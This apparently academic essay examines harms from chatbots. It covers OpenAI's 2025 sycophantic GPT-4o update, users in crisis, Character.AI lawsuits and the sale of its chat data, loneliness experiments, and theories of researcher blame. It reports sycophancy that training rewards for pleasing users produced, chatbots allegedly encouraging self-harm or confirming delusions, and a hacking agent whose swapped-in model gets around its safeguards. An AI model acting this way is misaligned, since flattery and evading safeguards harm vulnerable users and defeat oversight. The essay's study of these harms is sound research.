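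OpenAI's staff had already been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and the company had research under way on emotional reliance. But none of the tests a model had to go through before release measured sycophancy. The update did well on the tests OpenAI did run, and the small number of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

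Users' approval had probably helped cause the problem. In one stage of training, a scoring process rates the model's replies using several "reward signals", and the model changes so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like agreement, and OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it alone.

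Dinan and colleagues were right about the behaviour but only partly right about its cause. They attributed the yea-sayer effect largely to models' poor grasp of context, and recommended improving their understanding of language. By 2025 models understood far more but could still agree too much, because training had rewarded them for pleasing people. Dinan and colleagues also briefly noted that researchers usually judged chatbots by how human-like or engaging they were, and that these measures ignored real-world effects. This observation fits the events of April 2025 better than their yea-sayer category does.

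OpenAI's account documents the model's behaviour and gives a plausible cause for it, but includes no count of the people who quit a job or stopped speaking to a relative that weekend because ChatGPT praised the idea. There may have been many or very few.

### Users in crisis

Later that year the company estimated how many of its users might be in trouble. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the estimates for a given week were:

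- 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.
- 0.15% showed signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.
- 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

Some people fall into more than one group. With 500 million weekly users, 0.15% would be 750,000 people.

These figures don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. Any group of several hundred million people includes many in distress, and OpenAI did not compare its users with similar people who don't use a chatbot. The figures are also hard to measure accurately because the signs are so rare. OpenAI gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Suppose a million people take a test for it that is right 99% of the time. The test will flag 99 of the 100 people who are ill, along with about 10,000 who are healthy. OpenAI accepts some false alarms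 so that it misses fewer real cases.

The figures support the prediction that people would turn to chatbots in a crisis, but they don't measure how well the chatbots replied. OpenAI tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about serious mental health problems. An earlier version of GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 27% of them, and the updated version in 92%. The company chose these conversations because models were likely to fail on them, so the failure rate in ordinary use was much lower. OpenAI also evaluated its own models, with the help of clinicians who agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time about whether a reply was acceptable.

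One danger in those conversations is that a chatbot will confirm a user's delusion, for instance that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. Neither 2021 paper singles this out. Dinan and colleagues discuss medical advice, self-harm and emergencies such as fires. Weidinger and colleagues come close when they say that a model could make someone more confident of an unfounded opinion, but they were thinking of political polarisation. On a generous reading, a confirmed delusion could be a case of the yea-sayer effect, but a team that had tested its chatbot for agreement with sexist remarks would not have found it.

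OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it was adding emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests, four years after Dinan and colleagues described unhealthy reliance on a companion.

### What the Character.AI lawsuits can establish

Character.AI lets people create chatbots with their own personalities and talk to them, often as friends or romantic partners. In 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old user in Florida, died by suicide. His mother and other families sued, claiming that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the platform (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*). The company settled multiple lawsuits in 2026 (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

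OpenAI faces similar claims. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at its competitor Anthropic, used to end the part of a talk about sycophancy by saying "you could imagine how this could go very wrong". After the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged him to kill himself, Carlini wrote that nobody had to imagine it any more. *Are large language models worth it?* (Carlini, 2025) describes this suit and mentions seven more that followed.

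A lawsuit of this kind can be good evidence of what a chatbot wrote, because the family may have the whole conversation, but it is much weaker evidence of what the conversation caused. A teenager may turn to a chatbot because they are already in despair, and nobody can know what would have happened without the chatbot. A trial might have tested the competing explanations, but a settlement ends the case without a ruling on them. Even a proven case wouldn't show how common such cases are. So the claim that chatbots have contributed to deaths is a serious allegation, and it matches a danger Dinan and colleagues described in advance.

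The company's bankruptcy in October 2026 doesn't settle the question either. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) attributes the bankruptcy to "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", and a company can run out of money for reasons unrelated to whether it hurt anyone.

But the bankruptcy revealed another problem, because the company's assets included its users' conversations. Forty-two state attorneys general tried to block the sale. They said the data included the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors, Harrison Dupré reports. On 2 December the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which had offered over $32 million, as the winning bidder for the platform. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the buyer will receive adults' chat histories so that the service can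 continue, but no accounts or data of users under 18. The sale still needs court approval, and a hearing is due on 7 and 8 December.

The 2021 papers foresaw part of this. Weidinger and colleagues warned that people would tell a human-like chatbot things they would keep from another person, and that somebody might exploit this. Dinan and colleagues worried about companies recording intimate conversations to improve their models. Neither group considered what would happen to the recordings if a company failed.

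### Do chatbots make people lonelier?

For the fear that chatbots would displace human company, there are now several experiments, and they don't all point the same way.

For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive one, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. Four of the eleven researchers worked at OpenAI. On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the month but also socialised slightly less with other people. Because every participant used a chatbot, we can't tell whether it caused either change. Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could have caused them.

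This experiment is usually remembered for finding that people who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had been at the start. This is only a correlation, because Fang and colleagues assigned the topic and the voice at random but let participants decide how long to talk. Someone who is having a lonely month may talk to ChatGPT more because of it. The random assignment does give some evidence about design. People assigned to discuss personal topics became slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent on the chatbot. This comparison is also imperfect, because the researchers adjusted for time spent, which the assigned topic affected.

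In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how friendly the chatbot was. They found a pattern in an open-weights model's internal activity that went with seeking a relationship with the user. By adding or subtracting this pattern, they made five versions, from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, expressed feelings and showed personal interest. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of the versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later.

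In the first session, participants rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference was only 4 points. But people who talked to the warmer versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month. So they became more attached to the chatbot while enjoying it less. Four weeks of conversation brought no discernible benefit to their psychological and social health, though this does not show that it harmed them. Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, they can say that warmth caused the attachment. They also concluded that people's first impressions, which companies often use in training, overestimate how much they will like such a chatbot later. OpenAI had relied on similar evidence when it released the April update.

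The most surprising result comes from an experiment that cut regular users off from chatbots. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to go without AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. They enforced this by blocking more than thirty such services. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.1 of a standard deviation, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile for loneliness to about the 46th. The two-week group also saw more people in person, but there was no significant effect on mood or broader psychological well-being.

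Most participants in Zhao and colleagues' study used ChatGPT as a tool rather than a companion. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that when they went without AI, they asked friends, relatives or colleagues the questions they would otherwise have asked ChatGPT. Dinan and colleagues had expected human contact to suffer because chatbots were such good company. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that it can also suffer because people no longer need to ask each other for practical help.

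The results call for caution because participants knew whether they still had ChatGPT, and people who have given something up for an experiment may make a special effort to go out. The recruitment rules excluded anyone who wouldn't abstain for $40 a week, so the sample may lack the most dependent users. The difference in loneliness was still present at the follow-up two weeks later, but only 442 of the 625 participants took part in it.

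*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes other experiments, in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness for a time. It helped more than watching YouTube and about as much as talking to a human stranger.

The same overview, published in 2026, cites a six-week study in which college students given a wellness companion felt better than those without one. In another study, texting a chatbot every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen person. These results are compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding, because a conversation can comfort someone this evening and still replace a phone call that would have helped more over the following month.

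### From four weeks to ten years

A four-week trial can compare two designs, show the direction in which users start to change, and rule out a large, immediate effect on the average user. But its results quickly become unreliable for predicting long-term effects. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, sadness at the end of conversations rose by 1.92 points a week. At that rate it would pass the top of a 100-point scale in about a year, so the trend must slow down or reverse, and we can't learn when from the trial. Much of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot.

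Some effects may also take time to appear. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, people who had gone without AI felt more competent and independent than the others, but only at the follow-up, two weeks after they were free to use it again. Those with older ChatGPT accounts benefited more from the break. This could mean that a chatbot's effects build up over years, or that early adopters already differed from other users when they started.

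Trials of this size are especially poor at detecting rare harms. Even if none of Fang and colleagues' 981 participants had come to serious harm during the month, the true rate could still have been 0.3%, which would be 1.5 million people among 500 million users. At that rate, a group of 981 has about a 5% chance of containing no cases.

Longer studies have problems too. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and tried to survey them again about twelve months later. Only 439 replied, and 108 of those had stopped using the service. People who were still heavily engaged with chatbots tended to spend less time with others in person and to have lower well-being. But the researchers measured all three at the same follow-up, so unhappiness or isolation may have come first. Once they accounted for engagement at the follow-up, engagement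 a year earlier did not directly predict well-being.

Researchers currently have to choose between experiments that give causal evidence over a month and studies that give only correlations over a year. Even if either kind of study ran for ten years, its findings would be about people who had grown used to models that no longer exist.

### The expected flood of political falsehood

Many researchers expected people to use language models to produce large amounts of cheap political disinformation. Partly for this reason, OpenAI released GPT-2, an early model, in stages in 2019. Weidinger and colleagues listed disinformation as an anticipated risk, and thought the greatest danger was that models would make an opinion falsely appear to be the majority view. They cited a 2017 US government consultation on internet regulation that simpler bots had swamped, and a student's blog post that reached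 the top of the technology forum Hacker News with few readers noticing that GPT-3 had written it. But they also noted that some experts thought hiring people to write disinformation would remain cheaper.

The 2024 elections were an early test of the forecasts about propaganda. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2024) examined 78 recorded uses of AI in elections worldwide. Half were not meant to deceive, and Kapoor and Narayanan argued that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. If that is right, the forecasters overestimated how much the cost of writing had limited propagandists. Propaganda also has to reach people willing to believe it, and a language model doesn't necessarily help with that.

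This evidence is better for fake videos and recordings, which people notice and report, than for text. A thousand invented comments on a local newspaper's website may leave no sign that a model wrote them. Nobody has shown that a flood occurred on the scale people feared, but less conspicuous use of the same tools could easily have gone unnoticed.

By 2025 the worry had also shifted towards the companies that run the chatbots. Carlini describes how Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, searched for Musk's opinion before answering questions about Israel and Palestine. Its developers called this unintended and said they had fixed it. In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues had mostly imagined outsiders using a model to spread propaganda, but a chatbot that favours one person's views can spread them without any outsider misusing it.

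### Comparing the forecasts with the record

The table sorts the main harms by how well the 2021 papers predicted them. "Observed" covers both faults in a chatbot's behaviour and injuries to people, so the last column lists the kind of evidence for each harm.

| | Harm | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| **Foreseen and observed** | Agreeing with users when it is bad for them | OpenAI documented the behaviour and withdrew the update; nobody counted the people harmed |
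| | Unsafe replies to people in crisis | Failures in OpenAI's tests; deaths alleged in lawsuits |
| | Emotional attachment to a chatbot | Causal, over four weeks (Kirk and colleagues) |
| **Foreseen, but not seen at the feared scale** | A flood of political falsehood | Recorded cases from 2024; weak for text |
| **Observed, but little foreseen** | Confirming delusions | Failures in OpenAI's tests; no proof that chatbots cause illness |
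| | Loneliness from using chatbots for everyday tasks | Causal but small, over two weeks (Zhao and colleagues) |
| | Sale of intimate conversations after a bankruptcy | Documented; awaiting court approval |
| **Still undecided** | Lasting damage to relationships | Short trials and a one-year correlation (Zhang and colleagues) |
| | Loss of skills | People felt more competent after a break from AI, which is not a test of skill |
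| | Less variety in language | A plausible mechanism, hard to test |

The most direct evidence on relationships concerns flattery. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five studies. In one, people discussed personal problems with an assigned AI every other day for three weeks. The title gives the main result. If the effect lasts, it would support Dinan and colleagues' fear that users would lose patience with other people, but three weeks is too short to show that friendships suffer.

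To find out whether people lose skills, researchers would have to take the chatbot away after months of use and compare the users with people who had practised without one. Effects on language are even harder to test. Weidinger and colleagues described a loop in which models tend to produce the most common phrasings, people pick these up, and later models are trained on what those people write. An experiment could show that people copy a chatbot's phrasing, but showing that this had made a whole language more uniform would take years. It would also require a comparison group of people who neither use chatbots nor read what they produce, and such people are getting harder to find.

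### Naming a harm and predicting it

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once we know it happened. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them that it had ended in a particular way. People generally rated an ending as more likely if he had told them it was the real one, even when it wasn't.

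Hindsight also affects how we read the 2021 papers. Dinan and colleagues' example of a companion that "always tells people what they most want to hear" now looks like a prediction of the GPT-4o update. In 2021 it was a single example in a long paper that also discussed privacy, stereotypes and natural disasters, and they did not single it out as a particular concern. How much they foresaw also depends on how broadly we define the yea-sayer effect. If it includes every case of a chatbot agreeing when it shouldn't, they foresaw almost everything that went wrong with sycophancy, but they foresaw much less if it only covers the kind of case in their examples, which is mostly agreement with prejudice.

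Neither paper estimated how large the harms would be or when they would come. Weidinger and colleagues used the same sentence for every anticipated risk they described, saying that further analysis was needed to establish how likely it was and in what circumstances. This was honest, but no later event could have proved them wrong. Dinan and colleagues gave no figure more precise than a hypothetical companion that comforts millions of people and harms "a handful". Four years later, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its users showed signs of heightened attachment in a given week. That is far more than a handful of people, though not all of them will have been harmed.

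The papers were also only partly right about who would be affected. They predicted problems for lonely people and for those who thought a chatbot was more human than it was. They said less about teenagers role-playing with fictional characters, and almost nothing about office workers who stopped asking one another for help.

Nobody in 2021 could have sensibly estimated how many people would confide in ChatGPT, because it didn't exist. The forecasts were still useful without numbers, because naming a harm tells a team what to test for. A team that reads about chatbots agreeing too readily can write a hundred conversations in which agreement would be dangerous, and decide in advance how many failures would stop the release. In April 2025 OpenAI knew about this harm and had people studying it, but had not yet made such a test part of its release process.

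## Are researchers to blame for harms they did not foresee?

A company can deserve blame for not testing for a harm it knows about, and also for never thinking of the harm, though for different reasons. *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists* (Douglas, 2003) explains how this applies to research.

### Recklessness and negligence

Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, starts from duties that everyone has. We are responsible for what we intend and, to some extent, for side effects. Douglas takes two categories of blameworthy side effect from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. People are reckless if they knowingly create an unreasonable risk, and negligent if they don't know they are creating one but should. Someone who burns the brush off a field in a dry summer without thinking about how to control the fire is negligent if it spreads to a neighbour's land. Someone who saw the danger and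 didn't care is reckless. Neither label applies if the risk is reasonable. Speeding through a city may be justified to get an injured person to hospital, but not for fun.

Some jobs release people from ordinary duties. A defence lawyer who learns of a client's past crime needn't report it. Douglas points out that this works only because the justice system gives other people the job of uncovering crime. In 1947 the physicist Percy Bridgman claimed a similar freedom for scientists, arguing that they could accept no handicaps in the search for knowledge.

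Douglas has two replies. First, gaining knowledge doesn't justify every harm, since nobody would hand over their children for experiments with chemicals, however much researchers might learn. Second, nobody else can take over all of scientists' duty to consider the harm their work might do. Many important choices, such as how to classify data, are made deep inside a project and may not appear in the published paper. Overseers would have to follow the work at every stage and have the power to change it, which would destroy the freedom Bridgman wanted to protect. So scientists must either accept the ordinary duties or give up much of their autonomy.

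This argument fits the team with the conversational model well. US review boards are not supposed to consider long-range effects, and conference reviewers usually see only the finished paper. The team may be the only people who have read the model's worst replies. Douglas (2021) adds in *Scientific freedom and social responsibility* that much of the current oversight system dates from a time when people expected less of scientists.

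Risky research need not stop because of this. Before the first test of a plutonium bomb, physicists worried that the explosion might start a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone. The test went ahead after Hans Bethe showed that this couldn't happen. Bethe could answer his question with physics, but a team that wonders whether its chatbot will weaken friendships over ten years may still not know after thinking just as hard.

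### What a reasonable researcher would know

Negligence depends on what somebody should have foreseen, and the usual test is what a reasonable person would have done in the same circumstances. Douglas thinks this test may be easier to apply to scientists than to the public, because scientists belong to close communities that discuss the implications of their work. For example, we can check whether colleagues had already raised concerns about a danger in print.

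Blame therefore depends partly on when a system was released. Dinan and colleagues warned in 2021 that a chatbot might agree with a user who talked about self-harm. A team that released a chatbot in 2023 without considering this could hardly call the danger unforeseeable, while a team that released one in 2016 had a better excuse. Looking up what people had written before the release also guards against hindsight bias.

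No one has read everything in the field, so it would be unfair to blame a researcher for missing one obscure paper. A fairer standard is to hold researchers responsible for what a competent person would find in a serious search. A team that wants a million users should be expected to search more thoroughly than one that wants fifty.

Judging researchers by what their colleagues usually do, however, would be too lenient. None of the 20 computer scientists whom Do and colleagues interviewed tried to anticipate unintended consequences as a regular part of their research. If a reasonable researcher is just a typical one, none of them could be negligent. In *The collective responsibilities of science*, Politi (2024) objects to Douglas's focus on individuals on related grounds, arguing that conscientious scientists can do harm by following their community's standards. The test should therefore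 be based on what is known in the field. Where that knowledge exists but the field's habits are bad, supervisors, conference chairs and others who shape those habits share the fault.

### When not knowing is the fault

The 2020 paper *Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders* lists five conditions that philosophers have proposed for blame: moral agency, causality, knowledge, freedom and wrongdoing. It notes that the unpredictability of new AI systems conflicts with the knowledge condition. But ignorance is a poor excuse if the person is to blame for it. Philosophers call this culpable ignorance.

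Feinberg, whom Douglas quotes, lists several ways people can be at fault for misjudging a risk. They may consider it too hastily, deliberately avoid seeing how large it is, or never ask whether harm could follow. A laboratory lead who tells students not to test the demo on questions about suicide, because bad results might delay the paper, is wilfully blind, while one who never thinks of such questions is only inattentive.

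On a stricter view, people deserve blame for ignorance only if they at some point knowingly chose not to find out. The inattentive lead would then not be to blame. The view has some appeal, because nobody can decide to look into a question that hasn't occurred to them. But it would also let people avoid blame by caring so little that no question ever occurred to them, which is hard to accept.

OpenAI released the April 2025 update despite some expert testers' doubts. By its own account, the company did not knowingly accept a serious danger, so recklessness is probably too strong a charge. The decision looks more like Feinberg's first kind of negligence, in which someone considers a risk but doesn't examine it closely enough.

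Even when a team is to blame for its ignorance, it isn't to blame for every later harm. Suppose a team skips a week of tests on how its chatbot replies to people in crisis. Ten years later, researchers discover that people who grew up with the chatbot confide less in their friends. The team was wrong to skip the tests, but the tests would not have revealed this effect. The team is therefore to blame for any bad crisis replies the tests would have caught, but not for the effect on friendship.

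Researchers have good reason to doubt that they have thought of everything. In a chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013), the psychologist Michael Smithson describes how people tend to underestimate the likelihood of events nobody has anticipated. Experts are also overconfident about quantities they have thought about. When people give a range that they are 90% sure contains the right answer, they are typically right less than half the time. So a team can know that its list of harms is probably incomplete without knowing what is missing, and it would be negligent to make no plans for that.

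### Duties without blame

Politi distinguishes backward-looking responsibility, such as blame, from forward-looking responsibility, such as a duty to prevent harm or bring about something good. The two are connected because we often blame people for failing in an earlier duty. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) similarly holds that people who helped cause a harm are morally accountable for it only if they also fell short of some duty or standard.

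The makers of CFCs in 1950 were probably not at fault for failing to foresee the ozone hole. After scientists described the mechanism in 1974, a manufacturer who ignored it would have been at fault. Similarly, a driver who hits a cyclist through no fault of their own still has to stop and call an ambulance, because they played a part in the accident and are there and able to help. Makers of a chatbot are in a similar position, since they know the system best and may be the only people who can change it.

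Researchers have a duty to watch for harm, warn people about it and repair what they can. They should keep reading users' complaints and new research on similar systems. If they learn of a danger, they should tell users and anyone running a copy, then correct the model or withdraw it. Hovy and Spruit similarly wrote that researchers might not be directly responsible for unintended consequences but could still raise awareness of them.

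The team should consider these duties when it chooses how to release the model. With a demo, it can fulfil all three, but after publishing the weights it can do little more than warn people. If the model later harms people, the team can't use the fact that the copies are out of its reach as an excuse, because it chose to publish the weights. The benefits of open weights may justify that choice, but the team has to weigh the loss of control against them.

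### Common defences

One defence is that researchers only make tools. In October 2024, van Miltenburg asked researchers who build text-generating systems about the negative effects of their technology (*Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation*, 2025). One called the question ridiculous and said people could ask the same about "matches, a hammer, a kitchen sink". Van Miltenburg replies that society pays academics to acquire and share knowledge, so they should consider how their work affects it. This gives researchers a reason to think about consequences, but it doesn't explain how a chatbot differs from a hammer.

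The philosopher Seumas Miller, also writing in Rappert and Selgelid's collection, gives a better answer. He defends a "no means to harm" principle, which forbids foreseeably giving people the means to do great harm deliberately if they would use them. Other considerations can override it, as when a government arms its police. The first explosives gave people a new way to do harm on a much larger scale, while a new baseball bat does not, because people have always hit one another with solid objects. The principle might well cover a model that makes large-scale fraud far easier, but not every program that somebody could misuse.

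Miller's principle is about malicious users, though, and a lonely person who comes to depend on a chatbot isn't one. In such cases the comparison with a hammer fails instead because a chatbot can urge its user to act on impulse, as the April version of GPT-4o did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) observes that technologies affect the decisions people make and how they make them.

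Developers sometimes blame the machine. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) lists this as one of four barriers to accountability, along with treating errors as "bugs". A language model can cause harm, but it isn't a moral agent, so it can't be blamed. Calling a harmful reply a bug makes it sound like bad luck, even though people chose the training data and the tests.

Another defence is that someone else would have done it. If a rival really is about to publish a similar model, withholding this one may prevent very little harm, and the team should take that into account. But the team may still be to blame for harm its own model does. Miller imagines five men who each stab a sixth man once, killing him. No single stab was necessary for his death, yet each man is fully responsible for it. The comparison is imperfect because the men intend to kill and research teams don't, but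 it shows that "it would have happened anyway" is not always an excuse.

The prediction about rivals can also be self-fulfilling, since every laboratory might release its model because it expects the others to. Miller worries that a company which expects its competitors to be less scrupulous will give too much weight to its own commercial interests. The philosopher Janet Kourany, whom Politi discusses, compares scientists to workers who can't change their conditions alone but can through a union. A research community that refused to do a certain kind of work could have much more effect than one team, so a team that is worried about its rivals might at least talk to them before it publishes. Even if someone else would have released a similar model, that doesn't excuse offering a demo with no age limit and no way to report problems.

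Finally, by the time a chatbot harms somebody, one team may have trained the model, another may have altered it, and a company may have sold it as a friend. People may say that too many others were involved for the researchers to be blamed. But according to Upworthy Science's *Who's Responsible If a Scientist's Work Is Used for Harm?*, researchers may share the blame if the misuse was easy to foresee, although anyone who deliberately misuses research is still the most to blame.

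Miller agrees that researchers may be less responsible for a harm when other people's actions come between it and their research. People may even have no responsibility for an outcome that is improbable, far in the future and dependent on many others. The long-term effects of chatbots are distant and depend on many people, but this exception also requires them to be improbable. A team that has no idea how likely a harm is can't use the exception, because it can't say that the harm is improbable.

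### Collective and distributed responsibility

Philosophers also disagree about who is responsible when people act together. Miller holds that the individuals are jointly responsible. They share a goal, and each does their part on the understanding that the others will do theirs. Someone who contributed a tiny part to a huge project, such as the mapping of the human genome, may have only a minimal share of the responsibility.

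Politi argues that the research group itself is responsible. One scientist can't do the research, consult the public and study every possible consequence, but a group can divide up the work. Politi uses Stephanie Collins's account of which groups can have duties. The members must be committed to following the group's decisions. The group must make those decisions in a way that takes members' views into account but doesn't just add up their preferences. And carrying out the decisions must require members to act on the group's behalf.

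A group with a shared goal and a way of making decisions can ask one member to look for harms, but the others still have "membership duties" to check that their colleague is doing the job and to step in if not. This is sensible advice for a small team with a demo, where one person can read the complaints as long as somebody else regularly asks what is in them. The advice is less useful for open weights, because the thousands of strangers who download a model have no shared goal or way of making decisions.

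*Faultless responsibility* (Floridi, 2016) deals with harms that arise in such loose networks when actions that are harmless in themselves combine to do damage. Floridi proposes that everyone who helped cause the harm should be held fully responsible by default, whatever they intended. People can escape responsibility by showing that they weren't involved, and the circumstances may reduce their share. The idea resembles strict liability in law, which can make someone pay for damage without proof of fault. Floridi's aim is to make everyone in the network change their behaviour so that the harm stops.

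Two Dutch court cases show how this could work. The law allowed two cyclists to ride side by side, but not three. In 1948 the Supreme Court ruled that when a third cyclist joined, all three were fully responsible, because any of them could easily have put things right. The law also allowed three boats to moor side by side on a particular river. When a fourth joined, the court held only the fourth responsible, because the others would have found it much harder to do anything about it.

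A team that has only released a demo can shut it down whenever it likes. Once the team has published the weights, it can do very little if someone else turns the model into a harmful product. But it gave up that control voluntarily, so it has a weaker claim to be excused than someone who never had control.

One objection is that holding people responsible for things they didn't intend is unfair. Floridi accepts that this is sometimes true, but replies that people would know the rule in advance, as Dutch cyclists do. This reply is much weaker for unforeseen harms, because cyclists who know the rule know exactly what to avoid, while researchers held responsible for any future harm may only learn to publish less. Floridi acknowledges that the approach could make people too cautious, and that careful people may adjust the most while reckless ones carry on.

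*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) applies Floridi's idea to AI agents that test computer systems by breaking into them. Such an agent consists of a language model and a program that connects it to hacking tools. Normally the user is mainly responsible for an attack, but on Floridi's view the agent's developers may be fully responsible too.

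Happe and colleagues then imagine a toolmaker who builds in the best available safeguards. Later the user replaces the language model with a more capable one, which gets around the safeguards in a way nobody could reasonably have anticipated. They argue that blaming the toolmaker would mean judging them by knowledge nobody had at the time. But the toolmaker still helped cause the harm and may still have duties because of their role. Floridi's account therefore seems better suited to deciding who should help prevent further harm than to deciding who deserves blame for harm already done.

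It is also getting harder for toolmakers to say they couldn't have anticipated such a change. According to Happe and colleagues, newer models raised the success rate of one existing tool 16- to 25-fold. A toolmaker who knows this should expect users to switch to stronger models, even if the toolmaker can't tell which safeguard will fail. Similarly, a team that publishes a conversational model should expect people to retrain it.

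### What researchers and other experts think

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed active NLP researchers in May and June 2022, asking whether it was unethical to build and publicly release a system that "can easily be used in harmful ways". Of the 327 respondents in the target group, 59% agreed at least weakly (74% of women and 53% of men). On average, respondents expected 57% to agree, which was close to the actual share.

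The survey's short label for this statement mentions only building such a system, not releasing it, but somebody could agree with the full statement and still think it fine to build the system and keep it in a laboratory. Michael and colleagues admit that the statement is vague, since the answer depends on how easily people could misuse the system and how the researchers release it. About 5% of those eligible responded, and 58% of the respondents were in the United States. The statement also describes foreseeable harm, so someone can agree with it without blaming researchers for unforeseen effects.

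Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023), in *Thorny Roses*, asked more detailed questions about deliberate misuse but received only 48 complete responses. Of these respondents, 77% considered the issue somewhat or very important to their research, and 46% thought about it often or always. The most common answer, from 31.8%, was that they did nothing to prevent misuse. Only 37.5% felt positive about their institution's support. People who finish a survey on misuse probably care about it more than most, so the field as a whole may do even less. Respondents also thought about misuse less after submitting a paper than while planning or writing it, even though evidence of real use begins to arrive only after publication.

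Van Miltenburg's 23 respondents came from a mailing list of 400 to 500 people, so they can't represent the field either. But besides misuse, they mentioned slow effects, such as AI companions replacing human relationships and language losing variety, so at least some researchers now think about harms that could take years to appear.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading other people's reasons. In late 2025, 272 AI experts rated how responsible different groups were for addressing 24 risks, on a scale from 1 to 5. They typically gave 4 or 5 to developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies. They mostly gave 2 or 3 to members of the public affected by AI, although they considered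 this group among the most vulnerable.

Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility by who should act, who can act, and who contributes to the harm. The ratings are therefore mainly about future duties, and a high score does not mean that a developer deserves blame for a harm it couldn't have foreseen. Expert ratings can't settle a moral question, but these fit the view that the people best able to prevent a harm should do most to prevent it.

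### A student, a laboratory lead and a company

Suppose a week before the team's demo opens, a doctoral student notices that the model sometimes encourages people to stop taking their medication. The student has to tell the others, and would be reckless to hide it. If the lead ignores the warning, it is less clear how far the student must go. Floridi notes that a successful executive can challenge a boss more easily than a young employee can. A student who needs the lead's signature on a thesis is in a similar position to the employee. The student can at least put the warning in writing and ask someone outside the team for help.

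The lead is more responsible because the lead can delay the release. The lead would be reckless to open the demo after hearing the warning, unless the lead had fixed the problem or had a very good reason to go ahead. If nobody had noticed the problem because the lead hadn't assigned anyone to test for it, the lead would be negligent, and the student might share a little of the blame for assuming that someone else had checked. Neither deserves blame for a harm that no reasonable test could have revealed, but the lead must still make sure that someone reads the complaints after the student has graduated.

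A company should answer for more than either of them. It can pay for better tests, correct the model for every user within a day or so, and study what happens to users over time. Its researchers may have no more power than the student because, as Miller points out, managers in many firms decide what to release. The researchers should report what they find, and the managers should answer for what they do with it.

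The number of users also affects what a company should know. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 10,000, the team with the demo would probably see no cases among its few hundred visitors and would not be to blame for missing the problem. A company with 500 million users would have about 50,000 cases and would be negligent if it never looked for them.

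## How can one choose when the odds of harm are unknown?

Suppose the team has looked hard for harms and fixed the ones it can. It still has to choose between publishing the weights, running only the demo and withholding the model, without knowing what any of these would do to people over ten years. The team might ignore the effects it can't foresee, because unknown benefits seem as likely as unknown harms and perhaps cancel them out. It would then base its decision on the effects it can foresee.

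Philosophers have long debated cluelessness. We are clueless about an act if we have no adequate basis for judging whether its total consequences are better or worse than those of the alternative.

### Do unknown effects cancel out?

In a 2000 paper, the philosopher James Lenman used cluelessness to attack consequentialism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* set out the argument. Many acts, both important and trivial, affect which people are born. Those people go on to act and have children, so the consequences anyone can foresee are a tiny part of the total. If the rightness of an act depends on all its consequences, we can almost never tell whether it is right. We couldn't even tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust. Since we obviously can, Lenman concludes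 that consequentialism is false.

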